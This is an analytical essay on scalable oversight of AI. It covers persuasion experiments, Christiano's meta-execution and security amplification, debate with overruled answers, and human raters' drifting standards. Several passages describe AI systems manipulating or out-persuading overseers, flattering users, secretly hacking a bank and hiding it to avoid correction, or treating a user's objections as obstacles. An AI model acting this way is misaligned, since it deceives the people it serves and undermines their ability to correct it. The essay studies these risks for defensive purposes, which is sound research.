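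### Experiments on steering and persuasion

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed that a trained AI adversary can steer people's choices without using arguments. They built models of how people learn and decide, trained adversaries against those models, and tested the adversaries on people in three simple laboratory tasks, which involved choosing between actions, holding back a response and dealing with another player. The experiments support Dai's point that machine learning can be applied to steering people. They don't show that anyone's values changed, since a person can be steered in a small game and still care about the same things afterwards.

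*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments on persuasion in conversation, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included finalists and champions of international debating competitions, who could choose the topics, were paid for eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

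| Human persuaders | Average shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts in the table are relative to people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI produced a shift of about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised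 it by about 7 pence.

The effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated them again, five to ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

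One result suggests that limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies could help protect H. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words with hardly any delay. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, about 55 words every minute and a half, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. H's designers could impose a limit like this without deciding which arguments are manipulative. The limit wouldn't make the arguments harmless, since the restricted AI still persuaded people as well as the best-prepared humans did. H also has to judge long and complicated plans, for which 55 words may be too few.

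Overseers may also be harder to persuade than these participants, who were members of the public on a paid survey site and mostly had no special knowledge of the policies. The data support this only slightly. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Training, colleagues and written guidelines might help H more than general knowledge does, but the experiments included nobody whose job was to resist persuasion. They also measured only single conversations between strangers, so they don't show how working with the same assistants for months would affect H.

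Persuasion can also move people towards the truth. In these conversations, some AI models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. But accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and whether people felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. If the same holds for H, the fact that an argument convinces H is little evidence that it is sound. Whether the persuasion does good or harm would then depend on the assistants' honesty and on checks by other people.

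People can change their opinion of a policy without changing their values. Someone may come to support a rent policy because they now believe it will lower rents, while caring about tenants as much as before. The AI persuaders relied mainly on information, so much of the 13-point shift probably reflects new beliefs about what policies do. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try to separate changes in belief from changes in values. They could have asked people, before and after the persuasion, how they would trade one outcome against another, such as how much extra tax they would accept to keep 100 families in their homes. If support for the policy changed but those trade-offs stayed the same, only beliefs had changed.

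Persuasion can still affect training after its effect on H fades. The system learns from the verdict H gives just after reading the page, when persuasion is strongest, and that label stays in the training data after she returns to her old opinion. Designers could ask H for a second verdict later and keep only the labels she confirms. But the researchers followed people up only once, so it isn't known how much of the effect would be gone after a week or a month. If H had to wait ten months in every round, twenty rounds would take almost seventeen years.

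## Splitting questions into pieces that are safe to judge

A persuasive AI lost its lead over coached debaters once researchers limited the length and speed of its replies. Christiano's plan for protecting H goes much further and would show each copy of H only a few words at a time. Understanding of the whole problem would have to come from how the copies pass messages to one another. Premise 4 is that splitting questions up this way does not remove H's errors.

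### Showing each person only a little

In the simplest version of amplification, H reads whatever fits into the time available, perhaps 15 minutes or a day. In low-bandwidth oversight, each copy of H accepts only inputs from a fixed, limited set. This limit covers both the original question and the answers from other copies. It is meant to keep out attacks, Christiano's word for messages that make a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Without the limit, one corrupted copy could pass the attack on to others, and a bigger tree has more copies where an attack could start.

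If the set is small enough, developers can record H's answer to every input in it, and a table of these answers could then replace H. Low-bandwidth oversight can therefore achieve only what repeated lookups in such a table could achieve.

Meta-execution is Christiano's method for answering large questions under this limit. For example, to decide whether an official should approve a late plan for the river basin, the first copy of H reads "Should the official approve [plan]?", where the brackets mark a pointer to unopened text. The copy can open a pointer, create another copy, send a copy a message and read the reply, or give its own answer and stop. It might ask another copy for the parts of [plan] and get back "[part one], followed by [the rest]". It then gives [part one] to a new copy and asks whether this part moves anybody's home. The process continues until a copy opens a pointer and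 finds only a few words, which it can judge directly, so no copy reads the whole plan.

Each copy also has a limited number of operations. The first might start with a billion, use one whenever it opens a pointer or sends a message, and pass on part of the remainder with each question it asks. A copy that runs out has to reply at once, even if only to ask for more.

Christiano hopes that a process like this will achieve security amplification, which means combining overseers into a group that is harder to mislead than any of its members. A majority vote protects well against random lapses, but not against a clever argument that would turn one copy of an overseer into a saboteur, because the same argument would turn the other copies too. Security amplification aims to make such an argument harder to find, and to multiply the difficulty in every round. It requires an H who is already fairly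 hard to mislead, and it doesn't address weaknesses that come from the training process rather than from H.

### How simple is simple enough?

To say when a question is simple enough to be safe, Christiano needs a measure of simplicity. He imagines asking H to pick a question at random, by any method that isn't deliberately harmful. Let µ(Q) be the probability that H picks question Q. The complexity of Q is then

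k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that H would pick one time in eight has a complexity of 3 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Christiano then asks when a subquestion Q′ is simpler than the question Q it came from. He supposes that half the time H picks a question by thinking of a larger one and choosing one of its N subquestions at random. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the larger questions that contain Q′, then

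µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

So Q′ is sure to be simpler than Q if Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total in the brackets. This means that someone who sees only the subquestion must not be able to guess its parent question with a probability above 1/(2N). With N = 16 subquestions, that limit is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion has to drop about 5 bits of information about its parent.

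"What does [this levee] cost to maintain?" easily meets the condition because hundreds of different plans could lead to it. "Will the villagers mind living in a tower forty kilometres from their churchyard?" probably does not, because a reader could tell which plan it came from. H could simplify it to "Will the villagers still be neighbours?", but that removes the detail that should have made her refuse. The condition guarantees that every split loses information, but not that the lost information is unimportant.

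Let k⁰ be the complexity below which questions are too simple to split any further, and let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. Christiano hopes that k⁰ is smaller than kᴬ. If so, the group can break any dangerous input into pieces too simple to contain an attack. Corrupting the group then takes a more complex input than corrupting one member. The designers can repeat the step with groups of groups until the simplest remaining attack is too complex for anyone to find.

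Christiano has given rough guesses about kᴬ. He would feel "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer, and "pretty unsafe" assuming this of 10³⁰. These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, and he doesn't know where between them attacks would start. Two words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10⁸ possibilities, and seven or eight words give about 10³⁰. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so the same limits might allow sentences of about 10 and 38 words.

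A team could test the lower guess by searching through 10⁸ random questions, though 10³⁰ would be too many for any team. Christiano estimates that one person generating a question every 30 seconds in a 40-hour week would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need fifty years to reach 10⁸. He suspects that testers who deliberately look for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, which could cut the time to between five years and a few weeks. If 10⁸ random questions turned up no attack, attacks of all kinds would very probably make up less than 3 in 10⁸ of the total, and each attack would then have a complexity of at least 25 bits.

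Christiano says that his definition of complexity can't be the right one and expects someone to improve on it. A more serious problem for premise 4 is that the testers would detect attacks by seeing that H stops cooperating, but value drift mostly consists of verdicts that H gives in good faith. "May we drown a simulated resident to improve a forecast?" has only ten words, and an H who willingly answered yes would pass the test. So the search could show that small questions don't make H stop cooperating, but not that H answers them well.

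### Three ways to mislead H

Christiano tested the idea of security amplification against three imagined weaknesses. He claims only that meta-execution could plausibly overcome them, not that he has shown it does.

In Christiano's simplest case, H fails badly on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire", and can't guard against this weakness because H doesn't know about it. Under meta-execution, no copy of H has to read the phrase. One copy receives "the string with list of characters [x]" and divides it into words. Other copies each hold one word and answer questions about it, and further copies assemble a description of the meaning, such as "[x] is not currently doing [w]". An attacker then has to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, which the copies can make difficult by varying their wording at random. Christiano grants that nothing would help if the harmful phrase were as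 common as "one more", because H would be too insecure to start with.

This works well for weaknesses that depend on the exact form of an input. The photograph of the smiling family would sway the river-basin official much less if no copy looked at it and one copy only reported that the summary includes a picture of people who may or may not live there.

H is harder to protect against an unreasonably compelling argument, one that convinces people without giving them a good reason, because somebody eventually has to evaluate it. The copies can do this indirectly, by asking whether [conclusion] follows from [premise one] and [premise two] without opening all three at once. They can then examine the record of their evaluation and ask whether those steps should have persuaded anyone. If one step was misleading, they can split it further. But the overall pattern of steps could still mislead them.

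In the worst case, an argument convinces H, and so do the record of H's evaluation, the record of how H checked that record, and so on at every level. Christiano calls this a fixed point. If such an argument exists, the difficulty of finding it limits how secure the group can be, no matter how many rounds are added. But he has trouble imagining a plausible example that is plainly wrong. He also suspects that an argument that survives so much scrutiny may be convincing for reasons H endorses, in which case it isn't clear that anything has gone wrong.

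The evolutionary argument that ended the official's concern for the townspeople may come close to an example. Copies of H could check every step from "natural selection favoured this feeling" to "the feeling is no evidence that neighbours matter" and find no fault. If the argument misled her, it was because it left out the replies. Checking the steps, and then checking the checks, doesn't reveal a consideration that nobody wrote down. A copy would have to ask what the argument omits, and answering that takes knowledge of the whole subject.

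Christiano's third case is an appeal to a broken intuition. Some questions take twenty seconds to ask and get an immediate answer that H can't explain or break down. His example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally. The group can't split such a reaction into parts, but it can ask many versions of the question with different details, look for general reasons to distrust intuition on that subject, compare H's answers to similar questions, and treat a strong reaction as a single piece of evidence. If the reaction persists after all this, Christiano again doubts that anyone has grounds for calling it a weakness.

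These precautions should work against the order and wording effects that moral philosophers showed in experiments, since random variation averages them out. The precautions work less well when H's intuitions are consistent but baseless. If every version of the question about the duplicate simulation makes H think of a backup file, the group will get the same answer a hundred times. Christiano would say that H has then endorsed the answer, and he may be right by the reflection standard, though most people wouldn't call a hundred quick reactions reflection.

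Christiano first published this proposal in 2016, when he considered meta-execution a plausible route to security amplification. In a later note, he wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible but that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own. The idea has attracted little attention since. One reader searched an AI safety forum, found one passing mention in three years, and asked why people had stopped discussing it. Another replied that it sounded like building a bureaucracy from well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

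### What disappears in the splitting

Dai's main objection is that splitting questions loses knowledge that people can use but can't explain. A translator who reads a whole sentence draws on years of experience that she could never write down as rules. If each copy of her sees only a word or two, the group loses this experience. Christiano accepts this and proposes to go on splitting anyway. He expects that after enough rounds the system may not know French at all and may have to consult a dictionary. He calls the result an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hopes that many copies of this overseer could still work out anything, given time, by making good use of outside information such as dictionaries and human experts.

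Dai argues that helpfulness depends on the same kind of hidden knowledge. When he tries to be helpful and leave someone in control, he forms a picture of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general. He uses it to interpret the request, which he then balances against the person's morals and wishes. He can't explain most of this process, so he doubts that anyone could carry it out in small pieces. He expects the impoverished overseer to take requests too literally and to miss ambiguities without realising it. Consulting outside experts leads to the same choice, because large questions might corrupt them and small ones wouldn't draw out what they know.

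The tower in the river basin shows how this could affect moral judgment. The official would have had to picture the villagers' new life as a whole to realise that "keep the village together" also meant the fields and the churchyard. If one copy asks whether the residents will still be neighbours, another whether each flat is large enough and a third whether anyone is moving against their will, all the answers may be reassuring, but no copy sees enough to feel that something is missing.

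Christiano replied in part that Dai had expected too much of corrigibility. Dai had imagined an AI system that makes money for its user by secretly hacking a bank, because it doesn't know that the user would object. Christiano called this incompetence, and said it would be a failure of corrigibility only if the system hid the theft to avoid correction. Splitting a question into small pieces then has to preserve only a refusal to deceive or disempower people, which is much less than a full understanding of them. Dai accepted that he had been using the word differently.

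Christiano also expects the overseer's competence to recover. He hopes to find a small set of reasoning steps that becomes good at understanding people over successive rounds of amplification without starting to work against them, though he doesn't think anyone will find one that is good at it from the start. For translation, he suggested that copies could list the possible meanings of each phrase, check whether it is an idiom, and look up sentences that contain similar phrases. In another discussion, he described a game in which two debaters argue over what a picture shows. They support "it's a cat" with claims about its ears, support those with claims about lines and angles, and then let the judge look at a single pixel. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily after three rounds.

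Dai asked what would happen if the theory behind such a method were wrong. For example, if every copy of H lacked the concept of implicature (what speakers suggest without stating it), they would all make the same mistake. No one could tell from a complaint about a bad translation which part of an enormous tree had caused the error. Christiano proposed adding the complaint to a growing record of experience and relying on the system to learn from it, with some careful trial and error.

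That answer is reasonable for translation, where readers notice bad sentences. It's much weaker for the moral questions in premise 2, because a complaint from the simulated residents wouldn't settle whether they suffer. The debaters in a game about a picture can also see the correct answer, whereas the official and her assistants may all be guessing.

Christiano claims less for his method on moral questions. He said in the same discussion that an AI that harms simulated minds because it doesn't recognise the moral problem is making a mistake, but is still trying to do what its user wants. He accepted that moral progress might lag behind other progress in a world that relied on his approach. He also granted that even a set of reasoning steps with all the properties he hopes for would leave open the question "Can we avoid value drift over the process of deliberation?" So his replies answer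 much of Dai's objection about helpfulness, but they don't contradict premise 4 where it concerns values.

### When good answers combine badly

Composite drift can occur even when no single answer leaves anything out. In Christiano's example, a group that wants to help a user asks one copy, "What does the user want?" It then gives the reply to another copy and asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound sensible, and both copies may answer correctly, but the two steps together can produce a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's values and treats the user's objections as an obstacle.

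Suppose, for example, that the assistants think there is an 80% chance that the official cares little about a wetland and a 20% chance that she cares about it deeply. Draining it gains her 10 points in the first case and loses her 100 in the second. Leaving it alone is worth 0 points either way, and asking her takes time worth 1 point to her.

| What the copies pass on | What the group does | Average value to the official |
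|---|---|---|
| Her most likely values | Drains the wetland | −12 |
| Both possibilities with their probabilities | Leaves the wetland alone | 0 |
| Both possibilities, and the fact that she can be asked | Asks her, then acts on her answer | +7 |

The copy behind the first row correctly named the official's most likely values, and the second copy correctly worked out which action best suits them. The loss happens between the two questions. Dai had assumed that the first answer would include the uncertainty, as in the second row. Christiano replied that this isn't enough, because the group must also remember that these are guesses about a person who can still tell it more. He would have the second copy ask what to do given the group's best guess about her values, so that the question still takes the official into account. He would also want any copy to stop if it notices that a plan includes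 a step to prevent her from interfering.

A better question solves this case, but somebody has to know that it is better. Christiano says that being sensible isn't enough, and that the overseer has to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous when the group carries them out. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might manage this already, but he mainly counts on theoretical progress. He also describes a danger that could arise without anyone asking for it. As messages spread through the group, the ones most likely to be repeated will become more common, and some may start to steer the group towards goals nobody intended. He thinks further security amplification could probably handle this, though he found the subject confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

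### Experiments on divided work

Ought, a research organisation that studied how people can divide up thinking, tested whether a group can judge an argument when no member sees all of it. Owain Evans, who took part in the research, said the aim was to find out whether amplification, debate and similar methods are viable. The experiments used only people, not machine learning.

In Ought's (2020) experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from quotations, sometimes with intermediate claims. Another expert added quotations that undermined each step. Judges who hadn't read the review saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed. The researchers collected 2,722 judgments.

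| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, intermediate claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%, so the best result is a modest improvement. That result also overstates how well the method worked, because the researchers chose the passing mark for each row after seeing the data. Ought gives other settings for the longest arguments that lower accuracy to 59% or 55%. The results don't establish that longer arguments did better than shorter ones. Different judges often gave very different estimates for the same step.

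With a less favourable passing mark, the group wrongly accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, the judges overlooked the absence of key evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats". Someone who had read the whole review would have known that they were immature adults, since one was a college graduate, but this information was too scattered for a short quotation to convey. The group also rejected some true claims because the evidence was indirect. In one review, a paragraph describing a long series of small humiliations made the film sound good, though no single sentence praised it.

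These errors fit Dai's objection and the worry about arguments that leave something out, but they don't prove that splitting must fail. Ought expected deeper trees, better training and rebuttals in the critic's own words to help, but had not yet tried them. The task also concerned facts in a short text, where an expert could say who was right. An experiment on value judgments would have to do without an expert's answer, or compare the group's verdicts with those of people who had studied the whole case.

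Programmers had similar trouble in a relay experiment in late 2018. Each of 103 volunteers spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the code and notes to someone new. One person alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. The longest chain had 41 people and failed, probably because of a single faulty line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. The organisers did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and only 25 of the problems had more than five people work on them. The result is better evidence about handing over work without practice than about the limits of splitting.

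Early language models were also less accurate when they answered subquestions separately. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared several ways of having a model answer questions. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning was right 86.0% of the time. Breaking the question into subquestions and answering them together scored 85.6%, but answering each subquestion in isolation scored 81.8%. Almost all of the loss came from the isolation rather than the splitting. Losing a few points may be acceptable if people can check the reasoning more easily, and today's far more capable models might lose less. But the comparison only covers questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how much isolation would hurt answers about what someone would value.

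### Letting a debater overrule H

If splitting can't remove H's errors, designers could try to tolerate a limited number of them. In 2025, UK AISI proposed a way to do this for debate. The proposal fits amplification fairly well, because the debate stands in for a large tree of questions with human answers at its ends. It assumes that H is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

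Two AI debaters argue over a claim, which Alice defends and Bob attacks. Bob may choose a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of all questions, and whenever the debate reaches a question the rule covers, he replaces H's answer with whatever suits him. If both debaters had unlimited ability, Alice would win exactly when she had an argument that survives errors in any set of answers of that size.

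Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. Alice claims that the dam is safe. If her case depends on one answer about the borehole survey, Bob changes that answer and wins. The five reports that relied on the same survey would all fail, as they should. Alice is sure to win if she has eleven lines of argument, each sufficient by itself and no two sharing an answer, because Bob can break at most ten. The protocol therefore rewards arguments that don't depend on H being right about any one question.

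This is difficult to turn into a training method. Bob's rule would have to cover every possible question, which is far too much to write down. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to overrule each question as it comes up. Developers would reset Cliff after every question so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and would use random questions to check that Cliff doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance. Building Cliff up gradually during the debate might help, but the same question can come up in different branches, and it isn't clear how to divide the permitted share of rejections among them. It's also unclear how much of the guarantee still holds when the debaters have limited ability, as real ones do.

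A commenter raised a problem with the guarantee. Suppose a debate is about whether a particular program will ever stop running, and ε is measured across all possible programs. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can overrule all of them, and Alice has almost no chance unless she can prove her claim without help.

Questions about simulated minds are in the same position. They make up far less than 1% of what people ordinarily ask, so if ε is measured on ordinary questions, Bob could overrule all of H's judgments about the 60,000 simulated residents. Alice could not then use H's judgments to establish that the next forecast is permissible, or that it is wrong. The system would not rely on H where H has the least experience, which is cautious but leaves the official without a verdict. Developers could instead measure ε on the questions that the trained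 system sends. Questions about simulated residents might then make up 40% of the total, too many for Bob to overrule, but the developers would have to assume that H is wrong on no more than 1% of the questions sent, which Premises 2 and 3 give reasons to doubt.

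## Whether people keep the same standards from round to round

UK AISI's debate proposal allows H a limited number of errors but treats H as one unchanging function. Premise 5 is that nothing fixed pulls the process back, and an overseer can be a fixed point only if their own standards stay the same. In HCH they do, because every copy of H starts fresh. But employees who label data for months remember what they approved in earlier rounds, so their standards may change.

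If H's standards change during training, the trained system learns a mixture of the old and new ones. Suppose the river-basin official refused to move fifty households in round two and approved such a move in round nine. The model that imitates her learns from decisions made throughout training, so it may predict approval about half the time, which was never her view. Developers could give more weight to her recent decisions, but then the system would adopt any drift in her standards.

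### When clear cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people hold a concept constant while the mix of examples changes. In one of its seven experiments, 48 Harvard students saw 800 computer-generated faces for half a second each and decided whether each person was a threat. For some students, about half the faces always came from the threatening end of the scale. For the others, that share began to fall after 200 faces and reached 6% by the 351st. These students started to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless, while the other group's judgments stayed the same.

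Another experiment was closer to H's job. In it, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which other people had already rated. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieves itching and record their reaction when it makes them itch. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical by the earlier ratings, but for some students the share later fell to about 4%. By the end, those students were rejecting more of the borderline proposals than they had at the start.

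Amplification could produce the same shift. If the system learns to stop proposing cruel plans, the official will see few of them and may begin to reject plans she once found tolerable. The opposite shift is also possible. When Levari and colleagues showed students dots ranging from purple to blue and made blue dots more common, the students called fewer of the borderline dots blue. An official who sees a resettlement in every plan may likewise stop counting small resettlements as a harm, although the researchers didn't test whether ethical judgments shift this way.

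In the dot experiments, the shift occurred even when students knew that blue dots would become rarer. In another version, Levari and colleagues told some students to judge the same dot the same way throughout. They gave others the same instruction and promised them $10 if they were among the five most consistent. Going by the statistical coefficients, the shift was about a quarter larger than usual with the instruction alone and about 30% smaller with both the instruction and the offer of money. Paying H for consistency might therefore help a little, but the researchers did not test the instruction or the payment on the ethics proposals.

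An ethics board can become stricter without becoming worse, and the researchers take no position on whether it is good or bad when concepts widen in society. But if a reviewer learned that she had rejected the itching study only because she had seen few worse ones that week, she would probably not accept that as a reason. By the reflection standard, her judgment has gone wrong even if she could defend a stricter rule on other grounds.

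Feedback can reverse the effect. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers judged images of skin lesions. When told after each image whether they were right, those who saw few diseased lesions became more reluctant to call a lesion diseased and carried this reluctance into the next set of images. Without feedback, the volunteers showed only a weak, statistically insignificant tendency in the direction that Levari and colleagues had found. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also describes feedback as a factor that can determine which way people shift.

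H's standards could therefore move in opposite directions on different subjects. Engineers can tell the official whether she missed a faulty levee calculation, so after many sound calculations she may start to let faulty ones through. Nobody can tell her whether she was right about the simulated residents, so if cruel forecasts become rare, she is more likely to start counting milder ones as cruel.

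### When judging outputs changes the criteria

Levari and colleagues asked people to apply a concept they already had, but H will often have to work out what to look for while judging. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals do this in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. The participants graded a language model's attempts to pick out the names in 100 tweets, and a tool called EvalGen used their grades to choose automatic checks.

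Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted old ones. Two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant also said twice that they had failed an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades, and an overseer who did the same would give the next system a label she no longer agreed with.

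Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adjusting them to the behaviour of the particular model they were judging. They compare this with courts, where new cases keep coming and the standard is never fully settled, and with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover their students' common mistakes. Changing the model can start the process again. Iterated amplification produces a new assistant in every round, so H may never judge one kind of output for long.

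The study was small and had no comparison group. Some of the changes were probably improvements, since people often find out what they want by looking at examples. A participant who changes her rule to "most" because she realises that is what she meant all along has moved towards the standard she endorses, but one who makes the same edit because the model keeps failing has moved away from hers. To tell these cases apart, it might help to ask each participant which rule she would choose if the model could easily meet either.

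### Examiners over months and years

The experiments on faces, proposals and tweets each took place in a single sitting, as did the studies in which the order of moral dilemmas swayed philosophers. Examination boards have much longer records because they employ examiners to apply one standard for weeks or years and check whether the examiners do so. Researchers use the term "rater drift" for a change in an examiner's severity.

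In 2008, markers of a national English writing test in England took regular checks on scripts that an expert panel had already marked. A University of Bristol report, *Changes in the severity of marking as a function of number of scripts marked* (2009), analysed the results. On the shorter writing task, experienced markers began 0.4 of a mark too severe on average, and new markers 0.9. By the fifth check, experienced markers had become a quarter of a mark more lenient and new markers half a mark, which brought both groups closer to the experts. Most other changes were not statistically significant. The markers knew they were being monitored and could lose their jobs, so the figures may understate drift in ordinary marking.

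Studies over longer periods have found mixed results. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied raters who scored the lessons of 458 middle school teachers. The raters' severity drifted a lot in their first days, kept drifting for nearly two years and did not converge. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* is more reassuring. Over three rounds of a multi-state test, mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable, short English answers received slightly harsher marks, and essay scores moved in both directions. Together these shifts changed students' results by less than one scaled score point. The company scores tests, so it has an interest in this finding. Some of the shifts also cancel out when many marks are combined, which doesn't happen when a label depends on one official's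 verdict.

Some examiners are consistently stricter than others. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* compared the severity of 749 examiners in a clinical examination for doctors across two periods, 2000–01 and 2001–04. The correlation between the periods was 0.455, or 0.598 among the 157 examiners who had seen the most candidates. If severity follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.598 means that a busy examiner in the stricter half in the first period had about a 70% chance of being in the stricter half in the second. Examiners' positions shifted partly because their severity changed and partly because the estimates were imprecise.

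A correlation can't reveal a shift that everyone shares, because the correlation would be the same if every examiner had become stricter by the same amount. A shared shift is the most serious kind for amplification, because developers can't remove it by averaging the verdicts of many raters.

The examiners had marking schemes, expert panels and familiar subjects, and on the whole they kept their standards fairly well. H has none of this support when judging resettlement or simulated minds, so H's standards there are probably less stable.

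### The influence of AI advice

H works all day with assistants whose successors will learn from H's verdicts, whereas examiners don't usually take advice from candidates. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), participants read advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that flattering AI responses to people's personal conflicts left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they trusted the flattering models more.

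Both studies measured people's reactions soon after the advice, so they are evidence that an assistant can sway the label H gives at the time, but not that it has a lasting effect on H's standards. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested people months after their persuasion experiments, most of the AI's effect had faded.

But that result comes from a single conversation, and H would have a new one every working day. Suppose each week's conversations move H's view by one point, and a tenth of the accumulated shift fades every week. The shift will then level off at ten points, even though each week's influence almost disappears within a year. These numbers are invented, and people may get used to an assistant's arguments and stop responding to them. To test whether shifts accumulate, researchers would have to follow people who use the same assistant for months, then take the assistant away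 and test them again several weeks later.

Practice may also change how much H benefits from the assistants' evidence, as it did for Jain and colleagues' raters. This would alter the labels even if H's values stayed the same.

### Training and its costs

Christiano describes H as a managed process in which contractors receive coaching and discuss difficult cases. Exam boards have long done something similar, with uneven results. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tracked essay raters over five periods while team leaders received feedback and passed it on. The raters drifted towards the mean, but the planned comparison with a control group failed, so the effect of the feedback is unclear.

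In *"On the same page"?*, general practitioners who examined students received feedback on their marking. The researchers found no evidence that the feedback reduced differences in severity between examiners. The examiners estimated their own severity poorly before the feedback and even less accurately afterwards. An overseer who believes she has corrected for her own leniency may therefore be mistaken.

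Training can still be useful. For a doctoral thesis, Raczynski (2014) compared self-paced training for essay raters with more expensive group sessions and found them equally effective. More than 99% of the raters' scores were within one point of the experts' score. If this holds for H, developers could train overseers separately and avoid discussions in which one forceful colleague persuades the others.

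All these methods need someone to decide what the right score is. An essay board has experts to do this, but a coach in the river basin would have to decide what a village is owed. Suppose the coach teaches twenty officials that moving fewer than a hundred households needs no special justification. The officials will disagree less and seem steadier, but H, which now means the whole group and its instructions, will have changed, and every label on small resettlements will shift in the same direction. If the coach's rule came from reading the assistants' reports, the training will have spread the assistants' influence to officials who never read those reports.

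Developers could freeze the instructions after round one, but then H could not correct a mistake discovered in round three, and the officials would have to improvise whenever a plan contained something the instructions did not cover. Developers could instead replace the officials every few months, which would make H more like the fresh copies in HCH. That would lose the experience of the officials who leave, and newcomers may be the least consistent, given how much Casabianca and colleagues' raters drifted in their first days.

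In Levari and colleagues' comparison groups, people who kept seeing the same share of clear cases kept the same standard, which suggests a gentler remedy. Developers could mix old plans, some clearly acceptable and some clearly not, into H's work at a constant rate. This takes up H's time, and somebody still has to choose the clear cases, but nobody has to tell H how to judge the new plans.

### Measuring carry-over change

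Developers can detect a change in H without knowing the right answers by comparing H's verdicts with earlier ones. Exam boards already do this through trend scoring, which *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, by Donoghue and Sgammato, describes as having raters rescore a set of responses from an earlier occasion. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* applied a similar idea within one clinical exam. Examiners scored the same filmed performances 6.2% lower when they saw them late in the sequence than when they saw them early. Since the performances were identical, the difference must have come from the examiners.

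For H, developers could save 200 randomly chosen pages from round one and slip them in among the new questions in round nine. They would have to show the original pages, since the current assistants would write different ones. Some verdicts will change by chance, but chance should turn about as many refusals into approvals as approvals into refusals. Suppose the official now approves 30 plans that she once refused and refuses 8 that she once approved. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials, so she has almost certainly become more lenient.

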